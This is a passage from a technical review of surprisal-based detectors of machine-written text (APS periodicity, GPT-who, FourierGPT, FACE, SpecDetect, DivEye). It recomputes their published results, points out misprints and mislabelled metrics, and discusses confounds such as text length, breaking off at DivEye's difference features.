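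The lower errors in the selected texts don't support the claim that they are more periodic. A simpler explanation is that APS tends to select formulaic texts, such as listings and tables of rates, in which surprisal varies less overall. The periods may still be real. EDU waves stretch with the clauses, so they don't directly test for a fixed period.

### Human and machine news

Ou and colleagues then applied APS to pairs of human and machine texts. They took English and Chinese news from a dataset built for FACE, a metric for evaluating generated text by its spectrum. The human-written English articles came from the BBC. Llama 3 70B generated the English machine texts and Qwen2 72B generated the Chinese ones, each from the beginning of a human article.

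The third comparison used 150 human texts and 150 GPT-4o texts from EvoBench, a benchmark that tests how well detectors work on successive versions of the same generators. The sample came from the part of EvoBench based on XSum, another collection of BBC articles. *WaveDetect* (2026) lists four versions of GPT-4o in EvoBench, and Ou and colleagues don't specify which one they used.

| Texts | Number of each | Candidate: human | Candidate: machine | Valid period: human | Valid period: machine |
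|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5,000 | 20.64% | 37.64% | 14.80% | 30.06% |
| Chinese news | 5,000 | 24.18% | 31.84% | 18.86% | 24.62% |
| EvoBench | 150 | 6.00% | 12.67% | 3.33% | 7.33% |

Machine texts had valid periods more often in all three comparisons. With 5,000 texts on each side, chance can't explain the differences in BBC or Chinese news. The EvoBench difference is only 5 texts with valid periods against 11, and a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five if human and machine texts did not differ.

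The missing chance baseline matters less here, because human and machine texts without patterns should pass the first step equally often. A difference in the spread of surprisal values also cannot explain the difference in candidates, since APS compares each text with shuffled versions of itself. The results are therefore good evidence that the order of surprisal values differs between the human and machine news in these datasets.

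One might expect the opposite from the theory. Ou and colleagues hope detection will work because they assume that cognitive limits constrain how people produce language. If those limits caused regular cycles, human texts should have more of them than texts from a program without the same limits. A generator could learn such cycles from human writing, but that wouldn't explain why it produced twice as many.

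### Repetition and structure

Ou and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that generators sometimes repeat passages. When a passage occurs a second time, the measuring model can predict most of it from the first occurrence, but surprisal may still be high at the start, before it's clear what is being repeated. Several repeats of the same length would then produce evenly spaced peaks in surprisal.

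To check this, they examined 150 machine-written BBC texts, a random 10 per cent of those with a valid period. Eleven of them, or 7.33 per cent, contained repeated phrases or sentences. Reducing the number of machine-written texts with a valid period by that proportion lowers their share from 30.06 to 27.86 per cent, still far above the 14.80 per cent for human texts. Even allowing for the small sample, literal repetition can explain only a minor part of the gap.

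The second explanation is that generators give successive paragraphs a similar structure, while human writers vary theirs more. A machine-written article might have several paragraphs of about the same length, each beginning with a new claim and ending with a stock quotation. Surprisal might then rise and fall at regular intervals even if no sentence repeated. This fits the finding that the excess in machine texts was largest for periods over 50 tokens, although the study didn't measure paragraph structure directly. One could test it by comparing how much paragraph lengths vary in texts with and without a valid period.

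### Were the texts the same length?

The study doesn't report the lengths of the human and machine texts, which could affect the comparison. A patternless text has the same chance of passing the first step at any length, but a text with a weak pattern is more likely to pass if it is long. In a longer text, the random part of the variance is divided among more waves, so a wave from a real pattern stands out more.

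For an ordinary Fourier spectrum, the 90 per cent threshold is about 7 per cent of the variance in a text of 200 tokens and about 2 per cent in a text of 800. A pattern that accounts for 4 per cent of the variance would usually be missed in the shorter text but detected in the longer one. If the machine-written articles were longer than the real ones, they could have more detectable periods even if the underlying patterns were equally strong. If they were shorter, the comparison would understate the difference.

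Length also limits which periods can appear. A text of 150 tokens can't complete two cycles of 100 tokens, and machine texts differed most from human ones among the longer periods.

The human results suggest that differences between the datasets matter. In FACE, 20.64 per cent of human-written BBC articles had a candidate period, compared with 6 per cent in EvoBench. This difference is nearly as large as the one between human and machine BBC news in FACE. The two human samples may differ in length, in the kinds of article they include, or in how the datasets handle headings and line breaks.

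Cutting every text to the same number of tokens and running APS again would remove the effect of length. Until someone does this, length remains a serious alternative explanation for the evidence that machine news is more periodic, especially for the BBC articles, where the reported difference is largest.

### What a detector could do with this

Ou and colleagues don't build a detector, but their figures can be used to calculate how well the simplest one, which flags every text with a valid period, would work. On BBC news it would catch 30.06 per cent of the machine texts and pass 85.20 per cent of the human ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, would be 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a yes-or-no rule like this, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so it would be 0.576. Balanced accuracy would be 52.9 per cent on Chinese news and 52.0 per cent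 on EvoBench.

The false positive rate on BBC news would be 14.80 per cent. If one article in ten were machine-written, the detector would flag about 163 of every 1,000 articles, and people would have written 133 of those. Using the strength of the strongest wave instead of a yes-or-no result, or combining periods with other measures, might improve these figures, but the study doesn't test either approach.

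Ou and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions from unusually high periodicity in a text. It could reflect a writing assistant or a personal style, and people writing in a second language may use more regular, formulaic expressions.

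## GPT-who: evenness scores as a detector

Venkatraman and colleagues based a detector, GPT-who, on the UID hypothesis. It measures how evenly surprisal is spread through a text, and a simple classifier trained on these measurements distinguishes human from machine writing. If trained on examples from several generators, it can also guess which one produced a text.

### From a text to 44 numbers

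GPT-who first calculates each token's surprisal using OpenAI's unmodified GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It then computes four summary scores from the surprisal contour: the mean, the variance score, and the absolute and squared step scores.

It then slides a 20-token window along the contour and calculates the variance in surprisal at each position. The surprisal values from the windows with the lowest and highest variance become features, 20 from each, which brings the total to 44.

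With the contour 1, 1, 2, 7, 0, 9, 3, 3 and a window of three tokens instead of 20, the most even span is 1, 1, 2, with a variance of 0.2, and the least even is 7, 0, 9, with a variance of 14.9. GPT-who then reduces the text to ten numbers: a mean of 3.25, a variance score of 8.7, step scores of 4 and 27.4, and the six values in those two spans.

The classifier is a logistic regression:

ln[p(machine) / p(human)] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₄x₄₄

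The x's are the features, and training on labelled texts sets the weights w and the constant b. Venkatraman (2024), in *Text Authorship in the Age of Large Language Models*, reports that GPT-who needed about 20 minutes of training and 0.8 seconds per new text. BERT, an older Google language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify texts, needed about an hour and a half of training and two seconds per text.

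### Four benchmarks from before 2024

Venkatraman and colleagues tested GPT-who on four collections of text. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) built the first, *TURINGBENCH*, from 10,000 news articles, mostly about politics, and the text that 19 generators produced from their headlines. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) introduced the second, GPABenchmark, in *Check Me If You Can*. It pairs 150,000 research abstracts with 450,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, completed or polished. InTheWild covers ten kinds of writing, and ArguGPT consists of argumentative essays.

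| Benchmark | Generators | GPT-who (F1) | Fine-tuned BERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuringBench | 19, from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| InTheWild | 27, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| GPABenchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ArguGPT | GPT-2 XL and four GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The ArguGPT figures are for telling one generator from another, because the human essays were not public.

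These results are out of date. The newest generators tested are from early 2023, and researchers have since moved to other test sets, such as *OpenTuringBench* (2025), which uses open models. The results are still useful for comparing GPT-who with other detectors of its time and for seeing which of its features contributed most to detection.

### A misprint in the comparison with BERT

The TuringBench result looks more impressive than it should because the row of averages in the published comparison doesn't match the columns above it.

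| Detector | Printed average | Average of the column |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.827 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.879 |
| Classifier built for InTheWild | 0.88 | 0.612 |
| Stylometry | 0.82 | 0.819 |
| GPT-who | 0.88 | 0.885 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and the stylometric detector counts surface features such as word lengths and special characters. An earlier version of the paper by Venkatraman and colleagues gives BERT an average of 0.87, which matches the scores in that version's BERT column. The later figure of 0.61 makes GPT-who appear far ahead of BERT on this benchmark, when the two are practically level. Venkatraman says that GPT-who can beat fine-tuned models by 10 per cent on two benchmarks, but with the averages corrected, it does so only against BERT on InTheWild.

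Although GPT-who and BERT tied on average, their scores differed widely on some generators. GPT-who was much better at recognising text from GPT-2 XL (0.89 against 0.79) and from FAIR WMT20, a Facebook model (1.00 against 0.47). BERT was much better on the three versions of Grover, a news generator, scoring 0.97 or 0.98 against GPT-who's 0.72 to 0.81. Without FAIR WMT20, BERT would average 0.90 and GPT-who 0.88.

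Some generators were easy for every detector to identify. Articles from the large version of XLNet averaged 416 words but only 4.3 sentences, nearly 100 words per sentence, and GPT-who, BERT, RoBERTa and the stylometric detector all scored 1.00 on them.

GPT-who's lead over other detectors based on probabilities is large, but the comparison is unequal. GLTR, which ranks each word by how probable a language model considers it, averaged 0.57 on TuringBench. Uchendu and colleagues applied it with one fixed rule for every generator, classifying an article as human-written if at least 10 per cent of its words fell outside the 1,000 most probable. GPT-who learned a new set of weights for each of the 19 generators. The stylometric detector, which also learned from examples but used no surprisal, came within 0.07 of GPT-who.

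### Unfamiliar generators and subjects

A detector will have to classify text from generators that did not exist when it was trained. Two of the six tests in InTheWild simulate this by leaving certain generators or kinds of writing out of the training data.

| Test | GPT-who | BERT | Classifier built for InTheWild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators and subjects (four tests) | 0.86–0.93 | 0.49–0.98 | 0.78–0.97 |
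| Unseen generators | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Unseen subjects | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These figures don't support Venkatraman's claim that GPT-who generalizes better to unfamiliar data. The classifier built for InTheWild did better in both tests, and BERT did better on unseen generators. GPT-who's scores varied less than BERT's, and two scores of 0.49 on familiar material lowered BERT's average. Those scores are odd for a model that reached 0.84 on unseen generators, so something may have gone wrong in BERT's training.

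### Research abstracts and false accusations

The three tasks in GPABenchmark differ in how much of the text comes from the machine. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an abstract from a title. In the second, it wrote the second half of a human abstract from the first half. In the third, it rewrote a complete human abstract for clarity.

| Task | GPT-who | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
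| Written from a title | 98–99% | 85–98% |
| Completed | 80–90% | 73–91% |
| Polished | 62–75% | 52–73% |

The ranges cover three fields: computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. The last column is a baseline from Liu and colleagues, a standard classifier (a random forest) that uses only word frequencies. Its accuracy averages 79 per cent over the nine combinations of task and field, against 83 for GPT-who. The baseline was slightly more accurate for completed abstracts in computer science, at 87 per cent against 84. Surprisal therefore gave a small improvement over word frequencies here, mainly in the humanities. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.96 or more in every combination.

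GPT-who did far better than the public detectors of the time, which had no training on these abstracts, but the reported size of its lead is based on mislabelled figures. Liu and colleagues report the share of machine-written abstracts that each detector caught, and the later comparison with GPT-who prints those shares as F1 scores. For example, GPTZero caught 30.3 per cent of the computer science abstracts written from titles and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the human ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.46, not 0.30. The comparison overstates the F1 of OpenAI's detector, which is printed as 0.81 but should be about 0.70.

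The relabelling also leaves out the results for human abstracts. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-who wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of them as machine-written, and GPTZero about 2 per cent. GPT-who caught many more of the machine-written abstracts (83 per cent against 24), but it flagged too many human ones for a journal to rely on it alone.

### What the selected spans contribute

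Venkatraman reports what happens when GPT-who loses some of its features, a kind of experiment called an ablation. The figures are F1 scores.

| Features | TuringBench | InTheWild |
|---|---|---|
| Four summary scores only | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Summary scores and random spans | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Summary scores and selected spans of 4 tokens | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| … of 10 tokens | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| … of 15 tokens | 0.87 | 0.86 |
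| … of 20 tokens | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| … of 30 tokens | 0.86 | 0.87 |

(The 0.88 for InTheWild matches the average of the four tests on familiar material. Over all six tests, GPT-who averages 0.84.)

On TuringBench, the four summary scores achieve very little by themselves, with an F1 of 0.65. After cleaning, the benchmark has about 8,400 articles per author, so each test compares roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts. A detector that flagged every text as machine-written would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67 for the machine class. If the study calculates F1 this way, the four summary scores did slightly worse than flagging everything. If it averages F1 over the two classes, flagging everything would score 0.33, and 0.65 would be a modest success.

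Nearly all of GPT-who's performance on TuringBench therefore depends on the two selected spans. Random spans of the same text did not help, so the benefit comes from choosing the extreme ones.

Choosing a length of 20 tokens probably raised the reported scores a little. For each generator, the score at that length is identical to the test score that Venkatraman reports as GPT-who's main result, which suggests that the test data were also used to choose the length. Scores at 15, 20 and 30 tokens differ little on average, but for FAIR WMT20 they are 0.88, 1.00 and 0.89, which is hard to explain by anything in the writing.

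### Evenness or extremes?

Forty of the 44 features are raw surprisal values, and a logistic regression can only multiply them by weights and add them up. It can't calculate a variance from them, because variance depends on squares. If every weight is 1, the three-token spans 4, 4, 4 and 0, 4, 8 both contribute 12 to the sum, although only the first is even. The spans 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 4 are equally even, but they contribute 3 and 12.

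GPT-who uses evenness to find the spans, but the classifier mostly learns how high surprisal is inside them. With unequal weights it could also respond to shape, such as when the peak usually falls at the same end of the window. The most even span in a text is likely to be a run of very predictable tokens, such as a stock phrase or a long official name. The least even span will usually contain one of the highest peaks. In an otherwise flat window of n tokens, a single value h above the rest produces a variance of h²(n − 1)/n², so one peak 20 bits above the rest of a 20-token window gives a variance of 19.

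The results for four-token spans fit this reading, at least on TuringBench. Spans that short show almost nothing about how information flows through a passage, yet they raise F1 from 0.65 to 0.82, about three quarters of the full gain. On InTheWild they provide less than a third of the full gain, so longer spans may matter more there.

One could test this by replacing the two spans with the 20 lowest and 20 highest surprisal values in the text, wherever they occur. If F1 stayed near 0.88, the detector would need only the two ends of the distribution, not evenness or order.

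It is also unclear whether order matters. The selected spans depend on which tokens are near one another, since shuffling the contour would break up long predictable runs. But Venkatraman and colleagues don't report results for contours shuffled before the spans are chosen. They mention trying "re-ordered" spans along with random ones, but give a single set of figures, so readers can't separate the effect of order from that of selection.

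Selecting the most and least even windows could also make the results depend on text length. A longer article has more windows, so its most even window will tend to be more even and its least even window less even. In TuringBench, human articles average 233 words, while the generators' averages range from 101 to 416. But length can't be the main clue in every dataset. In GPABenchmark, human abstracts and machine abstracts written from titles had nearly the same average length (184 and 187 words), and GPT-who separated them almost perfectly. It did worst on polished abstracts, even though they were noticeably shorter than the originals.

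### People score as less even

Venkatraman and colleagues plotted the variance scores of human and machine texts by generator, subject and kind of writing. In most comparisons, the human texts had higher average variance, meaning their surprisal was less even, which is the opposite of what one might expect from UID. Scores also differed more among human writers than among texts from a single generator. Generators from the same family, such as the versions of GPT-2, had similar distributions.

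Venkatraman compared human replies in a collection of short chats with replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the human replies were again less even.

A higher variance can simply reflect higher surprisal. Doubling every value in a contour doubles the mean and quadruples the variance without changing the pattern. In the chat data, human replies with a higher average surprisal were also less even, with a correlation of magnitude 0.69. Machine text tends to consist of words to which a language model assigns high probability, which is the principle behind GLTR, so it should have a lower mean and, for that reason alone, often a lower variance. Average probability still helps detect text from newer generators. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports that a detector using only the likelihood of the text, computed with a small Llama model, had an average AUROC of 0.81 on test sets from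 three recent benchmarks.

The plots therefore show that surprisal varies more in human texts, but not that people pace information less evenly once the difference in average surprisal is removed. Comparing only texts with similar mean surprisal would test this. So would dividing each text's variance by the square of its mean, because that ratio does not change when every surprisal value doubles.

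Venkatraman and colleagues reply that their finding neither supports nor refutes UID, which makes no prediction about machine text. They also conjecture that GPT-2's probabilities are a poor substitute for human expectations, so a text's surprisal could be even for human readers but uneven for GPT-2. In their view, the features don't have to describe human cognition correctly to be useful for telling authors apart.

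The first part of the reply is sound, because UID compares only wordings available to the same writer. The point about GPT-2 is also plausible, but it applies equally to evidence for and against UID. If GPT-2 is too unlike a human reader for uneven scores to count against UID, then the steady information rate that Giulianelli and Fernández found in newspapers, also with GPT-2, can't count for much in UID's favour. Jaeger's original result for the word "that" would be unaffected, because it didn't rely on GPT-2.

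## FourierGPT: the frequency spectrum as a detector

GPT-who's features mix the order of surprisal values with their mean and variance. Another detector, FourierGPT, first rescales every text so that surprisal has the same mean and variance, then calculates the spectrum and looks for differences between human and machine texts. This makes it the most direct test of order among the detectors, although text length complicates the results.

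### Scoring generated text by its spectrum

FourierGPT adapts its method from *FACE* (Fourier analysis of cross-entropy; Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which measures the quality of generated text. *FACE* builds on Xu and Reitter's work on dialogue spectra. It calculates the spectra of a human text and a machine text, stretches them to the same number of points, and measures their similarity. Its most successful measure is spectral overlap, the area the two curves share as a fraction of the total.

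The comparison of FACE with human ratings used text from four sizes of GPT-2 with two sampling methods each, for eight data points. Spectral overlap had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings of how human-like the texts were, 0.76 with how interesting they were and 0.79 with how sensible they were. MAUVE, a metric that compares the meanings of texts, correlated more strongly with all three ratings (0.95, 0.81 and 0.86).

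FACE separates poor machine text from human text more easily than it does good machine text. Always choosing the most probable next token made the generated text very repetitive, and its overlap with human text was 0.20. The best machine text had an overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.45 to 0.47 between two sets of human texts. Even the human figures are close to chance, since two contours with the same length and variance but no order would have an expected overlap of about 0.41 (√2 − 1).

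FACE also keeps only the cosine part of each wave (aₖ in the earlier formula) and discards the sine part (bₖ). The contours 8, 5, 2, 5 and 5, 8, 5, 2 contain the same cycle, shifted by one token. For a period of four tokens, the cosine part is 6 in the first contour and 0 in the second, so FACE would detect the cycle only in the first.

This weakens another of its findings. Yang and colleagues averaged thousands of spectra and found a peak at the same frequency in human and machine texts. They interpret this as similar surprisal values recurring about every 8.3 tokens. But averaging the cosine parts of many texts of equal length gives the cosine part of their average contour. Cycles that start at different points in different texts cancel out, leaving what happens at the same position in every text, such as the steep fall in surprisal over the opening words.

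Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Generation Quality Using Spectral Distances of Surprisal*, call the original FACE metric "mathematically flawed" because it ignores the sine part of the Fourier transform. Their successor, FACE-2, uses both the sine and cosine parts, standardises surprisal as FourierGPT does, and adds new measures of distance between spectra.

The study tested whether FACE-2 ranks text from larger generators as closer to human text. Averaged over eight measuring models, the best version of FACE-2 ordered the sizes correctly in 40 per cent of English comparisons, against 36 per cent for the original FACE. With the most favourable measuring model, FACE-2 reached 60 per cent. The study gives the chance rate as one in six, which is correct for families with three sizes, but two of the four families had only two sizes, so the overall chance rate is one in three.

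Its agreement with human preferences is also uncertain. The ratings came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that includes no human-written text, so the study used GPT-4's answers as a substitute. That left five chatbots to rank. The highest correlation with human preferences was 0.82, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### How FourierGPT works

*Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for using relative surprisal. First, generators will keep getting better at matching the average probability of human text, so detectors that rely on that average will eventually fail. Second, absolute surprisal depends heavily on the measuring model, because a stronger model assigns higher probability to most texts.

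FourierGPT first standardises each contour by subtracting the text's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance:

zₜ = (sₜ − μ) / σ

The contours 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 become identical after this step, while 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8 remains different. (The published formula for σ omits the square root. This is presumably a misprint, because dividing by the variance would leave differences in spread.)

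Next comes the Fourier transform. The amplitude of the wave that completes k cycles in the text is

|Xₖ| = √(aₖ² + bₖ²)

where aₖ and bₖ now come from the standardised values. For a text of n tokens, the squared amplitudes always add up to n(n − 1), so a text with stronger slow waves must have weaker fast ones. Differences between two texts of the same length therefore come almost entirely from order. The exception is that one enormous peak and many moderate ones can give slightly different average amplitudes, even after shuffling.

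Before training a classifier, Xu and colleagues add a step that they expect to amplify weak cycles. They move the first value of the contour to the end, calculate a new spectrum, repeat this for every starting point, and average the spectra. But moving the values this way changes where each wave begins without changing its amplitude. For example, the contours 2, 8, 2, 8 and 8, 2, 8, 2 have the same amplitudes. Averaging the amplitudes therefore changes nothing, and averaging the sine and cosine parts separately would cancel every wave.

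FourierGPT classifies texts in two ways. The supervised version trains a standard classifier on labelled spectra and classifies one text at a time. The pairwise version takes a human text and a machine text from the same prompt and predicts which is which. It adds up the amplitudes of the slowest waves in each text, from k = 1 to a chosen cut-off, and compares the totals. Neither version gives explicit periods, and Ou and colleagues criticise Fourier-based methods for lacking a direct interpretation.

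### Nine sets of 150 pairs

The test data came from *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector of the same name that compares the probability of each token in a text with the probabilities of alternatives that a language model could have chosen. The data cover answers to biomedical questions from PubMedQA, stories from WritingPrompts, and BBC news from XSum. For each kind of writing and each of three generators, there are 150 pairs of human and machine texts. The machine stories and news articles continue the first 30 tokens of the human text, while the machine answers respond to the question alone.

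| Texts | Generator | Supervised accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Cut-off | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Medical answers | GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | GPT-3 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Stories | GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 23 | 0.96 |
| Stories | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 30 | 0.99 |
| Stories | GPT-3 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 6 | 0.96 |
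| News | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 29 | 0.91 |
| News | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 24 | 0.99 |
| News | GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 13 | 0.94 |

Xu and colleagues present the last column as accuracy, but Bao and colleagues report those figures as AUROC. This makes the supervised version of FourierGPT look worse than it should. If the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.77 at the best threshold. FourierGPT's 0.83 on GPT-4's medical answers might therefore be better than Fast-DetectGPT's result rather than slightly worse.

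The comparison is closer to fair for the pairwise version. Pairwise accuracy and AUROC both measure the probability of ranking a machine text and a human text correctly, but with pairwise accuracy the two texts are on the same subject. Matching the subjects removes some irrelevant variation, which usually makes the task easier. A fairer comparison would count how many of these pairs Fast-DetectGPT ranks correctly by giving the machine text the higher score.

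Even then, the pairwise version would have an advantage that real users lack, because exactly one of the two texts is guaranteed to be human. It also needs two texts from the same prompt, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so a teacher with a single essay can't use it.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Xu and colleagues report the best result for each condition after trying many settings. For the supervised version, they tried about 1,100 settings across six kinds of classifier. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, but reporting the best of many results still exaggerates performance. If only 100 classifiers guessed independently on 300 texts, the best would score about 0.57 on average. The results of 0.58 and 0.60 on medical answers are therefore weak evidence of any difference between human and machine text.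 The other seven results, from 0.72 to 0.83, are too high to explain this way.

The pairwise version has three settings: the cut-off, the measuring model and the direction of the difference. The best cut-off ranged from 2 to 30. GPT-2 XL was the better measuring model in five conditions and Mistral 7B in four. On 150 pairs, random guessing could score close to the lowest result, 0.61, if enough settings were tried, but it could not produce scores above 0.85.

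A bigger problem for users is that the direction of the difference between human and machine texts varies, so they can't interpret a result without knowing the generator and the kind of writing. In seven conditions, machine texts had stronger slow waves than human texts, which suggests that the machine texts' surprisal drifted more and zigzagged less. In GPT-4's stories and news, the human texts had stronger slow waves. Choosing the text with stronger slow waves as the machine's would have been right for only 15 per cent of the pairs with GPT-4 stories and 13 per cent of those with GPT-4 news.

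### Longer texts have taller spectra

Standardising removes differences in mean and variance but not in length. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, show that the average squared amplitude equals the number of tokens times the variance. After standardising, the variance is 1, so the typical amplitude grows with the square root of length. For patternless surprisal values,

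average amplitude ≈ 0.89√n

The average amplitude is about 8.9 for a patternless text of 100 tokens and about 10.6 for a patternless text of 144 tokens. The pairwise rule adds up these amplitudes without correcting for length, so the longer text tends to get the higher total.

A difference of this size could be enough for high accuracy. Amplitudes vary by chance, but summing many of them reduces the effect of that variation. The 144-token text would have the higher total in about 89 per cent of pairs with a cut-off of 25, and in about 66 per cent with a cut-off of 3, even though neither text had any pattern. In the four conditions where the best cut-off was between 23 and 30, reported accuracy was 85 to 92 per cent, so a moderate difference in length could explain all of that accuracy. Length could also explain the change of direction if GPT-4's stories and news articles were shorter than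 the human ones.

Length alone is a harder explanation to support for the medical answers because their best cut-offs were so low. With a cut-off of 3, the machine answers would have to be about 3.4 times as long as the human ones for length alone to give an accuracy of 91 per cent. The answers averaged 35 words, but this figure isn't broken down into human and machine answers.

The cut-off also means different things in texts of different lengths, because it is set by wave number rather than by period in tokens. The third wave has a period of 20 tokens in a 60-token text but about 67 in a 200-token text. A fair comparison needs texts of equal length, since dividing the amplitudes by √n would correct their height but not the difference in period.

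Xu and colleagues shortened the stories and news articles to their first 50, 100 or 150 tokens. Pairwise accuracy was higher for stories cut to 150 tokens than for the full texts. If nearly all the stories had at least 150 tokens to begin with, this is the best evidence that FourierGPT detects more than length. Spectra of shorter excerpts were harder to tell apart, as expected when the two texts in a pair share their first 30 tokens. If the analysis included this shared opening, it made up 60 per cent of each 50-token excerpt.

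They left out the medical answers because these were already short, so they did not test the texts on which FourierGPT did best against Fast-DetectGPT at equal lengths.

Xu and colleagues repeated the pairwise test with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the previous one. Average accuracy was 0.79 on stories, 0.73 on news and 0.65 on medical answers, and the best result was 0.91 on GPT-3.5's stories. They describe this best result as better than Fast-DetectGPT, but their table gives Fast-DetectGPT 0.99 on those stories. They conclude that the way surprisal changes over time is so distinctive that even a crude estimate reveals it. The results are also consistent with an effect of text length, which would appear whichever model was used to measure surprisal.

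### Answers that begin with "Yes" or "No"

Xu and colleagues read the medical answers to find out what the spectrum was detecting. Of GPT-4's 150 answers, 78 began with "Yes" and 10 with "No". GPT-3.5 began 37 answers with one of these words, and GPT-3 began 64. None of the 450 human answers did.

They suggest that people hedge more on difficult questions, while generators sound certain. A simpler explanation is that PubMedQA takes its human answers from the conclusions of research abstracts, and scientists rarely begin a conclusion with "Yes".

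A detector could use this habit without measuring surprisal, by labeling an answer machine-written if it begins with "Yes" or "No" and human otherwise. Its accuracy, calculated from the counts above, compares well with FourierGPT's.

| Generator | Answers beginning "Yes" or "No" | Accuracy of the one-word rule | FourierGPT, supervised | FourierGPT, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 of 150 | 79% | 83% | 91% |
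| GPT-3.5 | 37 of 150 | 62% | 60% | 95% |
| GPT-3 | 64 of 150 | 71% | 58% | 69% |

The one-word rule gets the same accuracy on pairs if it guesses whenever neither answer begins with "Yes" or "No". It beats the supervised version for two of the three generators and the pairwise version for GPT-3.

When Xu and colleagues removed the "Yes" or "No" from GPT-4's answers and recalculated surprisal, the slow waves became weaker and the fast ones stronger, which moved the average spectrum closer to the human one. Part of the difference FourierGPT detects in GPT-4's answers therefore comes from the first word rather than from a rhythm that runs through the text. They compared spectra rather than accuracies, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct decisions depended on that word.

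The habit of opening with "Yes" or "No" can't explain the best result, 95 per cent on GPT-3.5's answers, because only a quarter of those answers began that way. Something else must separate those pairs, which could be a real difference in order or much longer machine answers.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues replaced the surprisal of all nouns, verbs and adjectives and found that the spectrum of GPT-4's text changed more than that of human text, especially with the bigram model. They take this as a sign that human text is more random and so less sensitive to disruption. But the bigram model's replacements were random values, so a text with more nouns, verbs and adjectives would change more for that reason alone.

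### Later tests

*SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the spectrum, but it doesn't standardise surprisal. It subtracts the mean and adds up the squared amplitudes. This total depends only on the variance and the length, so SpecDetect measures the spread of the surprisal values rather than their order. Its average AUROC over twelve generators was 0.89, compared with 0.76 for average log-probability. Human texts had the higher totals, which agrees with GPT-who's finding that surprisal varies more in human writing.

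While designing SpecDetect, the same team also examined the shape of the spectrum, which does depend on order. One measure was the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by the squared amplitude of each wave. Across news, stories and Reddit answers, the centroids of human text overlapped substantially with those of text from GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo.

This is evidence against a large overall difference in order, but it doesn't directly contradict FourierGPT. The centroid summarises all frequencies in one number, so it could miss a difference in the lowest few.

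In *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) independently tested FourierGPT as one of several detectors they tried to improve. They used GPT-2 as the measuring model, trained on essays by people and by the generator GPT4All, and tested on essays from GPT4All and four other generators.

| Generator of the essays | FourierGPT (AUROC) | Machine essays caught at a 1% false positive rate | Average log-probability (AUROC) |
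|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | 0.997 | 98% | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT | 0.996 | 92% | 0.99 |
| ChatGLM | 0.997 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Dolly | 0.997 | 98% | 0.91 |
| Claude | 0.524 | 0% | 0.93 |

FourierGPT, trained on GPT-4's answers, achieved AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.98 on short answers to general-knowledge questions. These results are much stronger than the original supervised version's, and most are for generators the classifier had not seen in training. The standardised spectrum clearly contains information that distinguishes many machine texts from human ones.

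The failure on Claude makes it less likely that this is a general property of machine writing. Wu and colleagues describe no step to equalise text length in their experimental set-up, and length could produce this pattern if Claude's essays were about as long as the human ones and the other generators' essays were not. A real difference in order that Claude doesn't share could also produce it. Cutting every essay to the same number of tokens and then applying the shuffle test would distinguish between these explanations.

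## DivEye and Lastde: step-to-step changes as detector features

FourierGPT removes differences in the spread of surprisal before analysing its order. The detectors DivEye and Lastde keep these differences and add features that compare neighbouring tokens. Their designers believe these features capture how surprisal changes over the course of a text. But the features respond to spread as well as order, so a detector can do well with them even if order contributes nothing.

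### DivEye's nine features

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, compute surprisal with GPT-2 and reduce each text to nine numbers. Four of these are the mean μ, variance σ², skewness and kurtosis of the surprisal values.

skewness = average of [(sₜ − μ) / σ]³

kurtosis = average of [(sₜ − μ) / σ]⁴ − 3

Skewness is positive when a text has many predictable tokens and a few very surprising ones. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Shuffling the contour changes none of these four numbers.

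The other five features come from first differences, which are the steps between neighbouring tokens, and second differences, which are the changes from one step to the next:

Δₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

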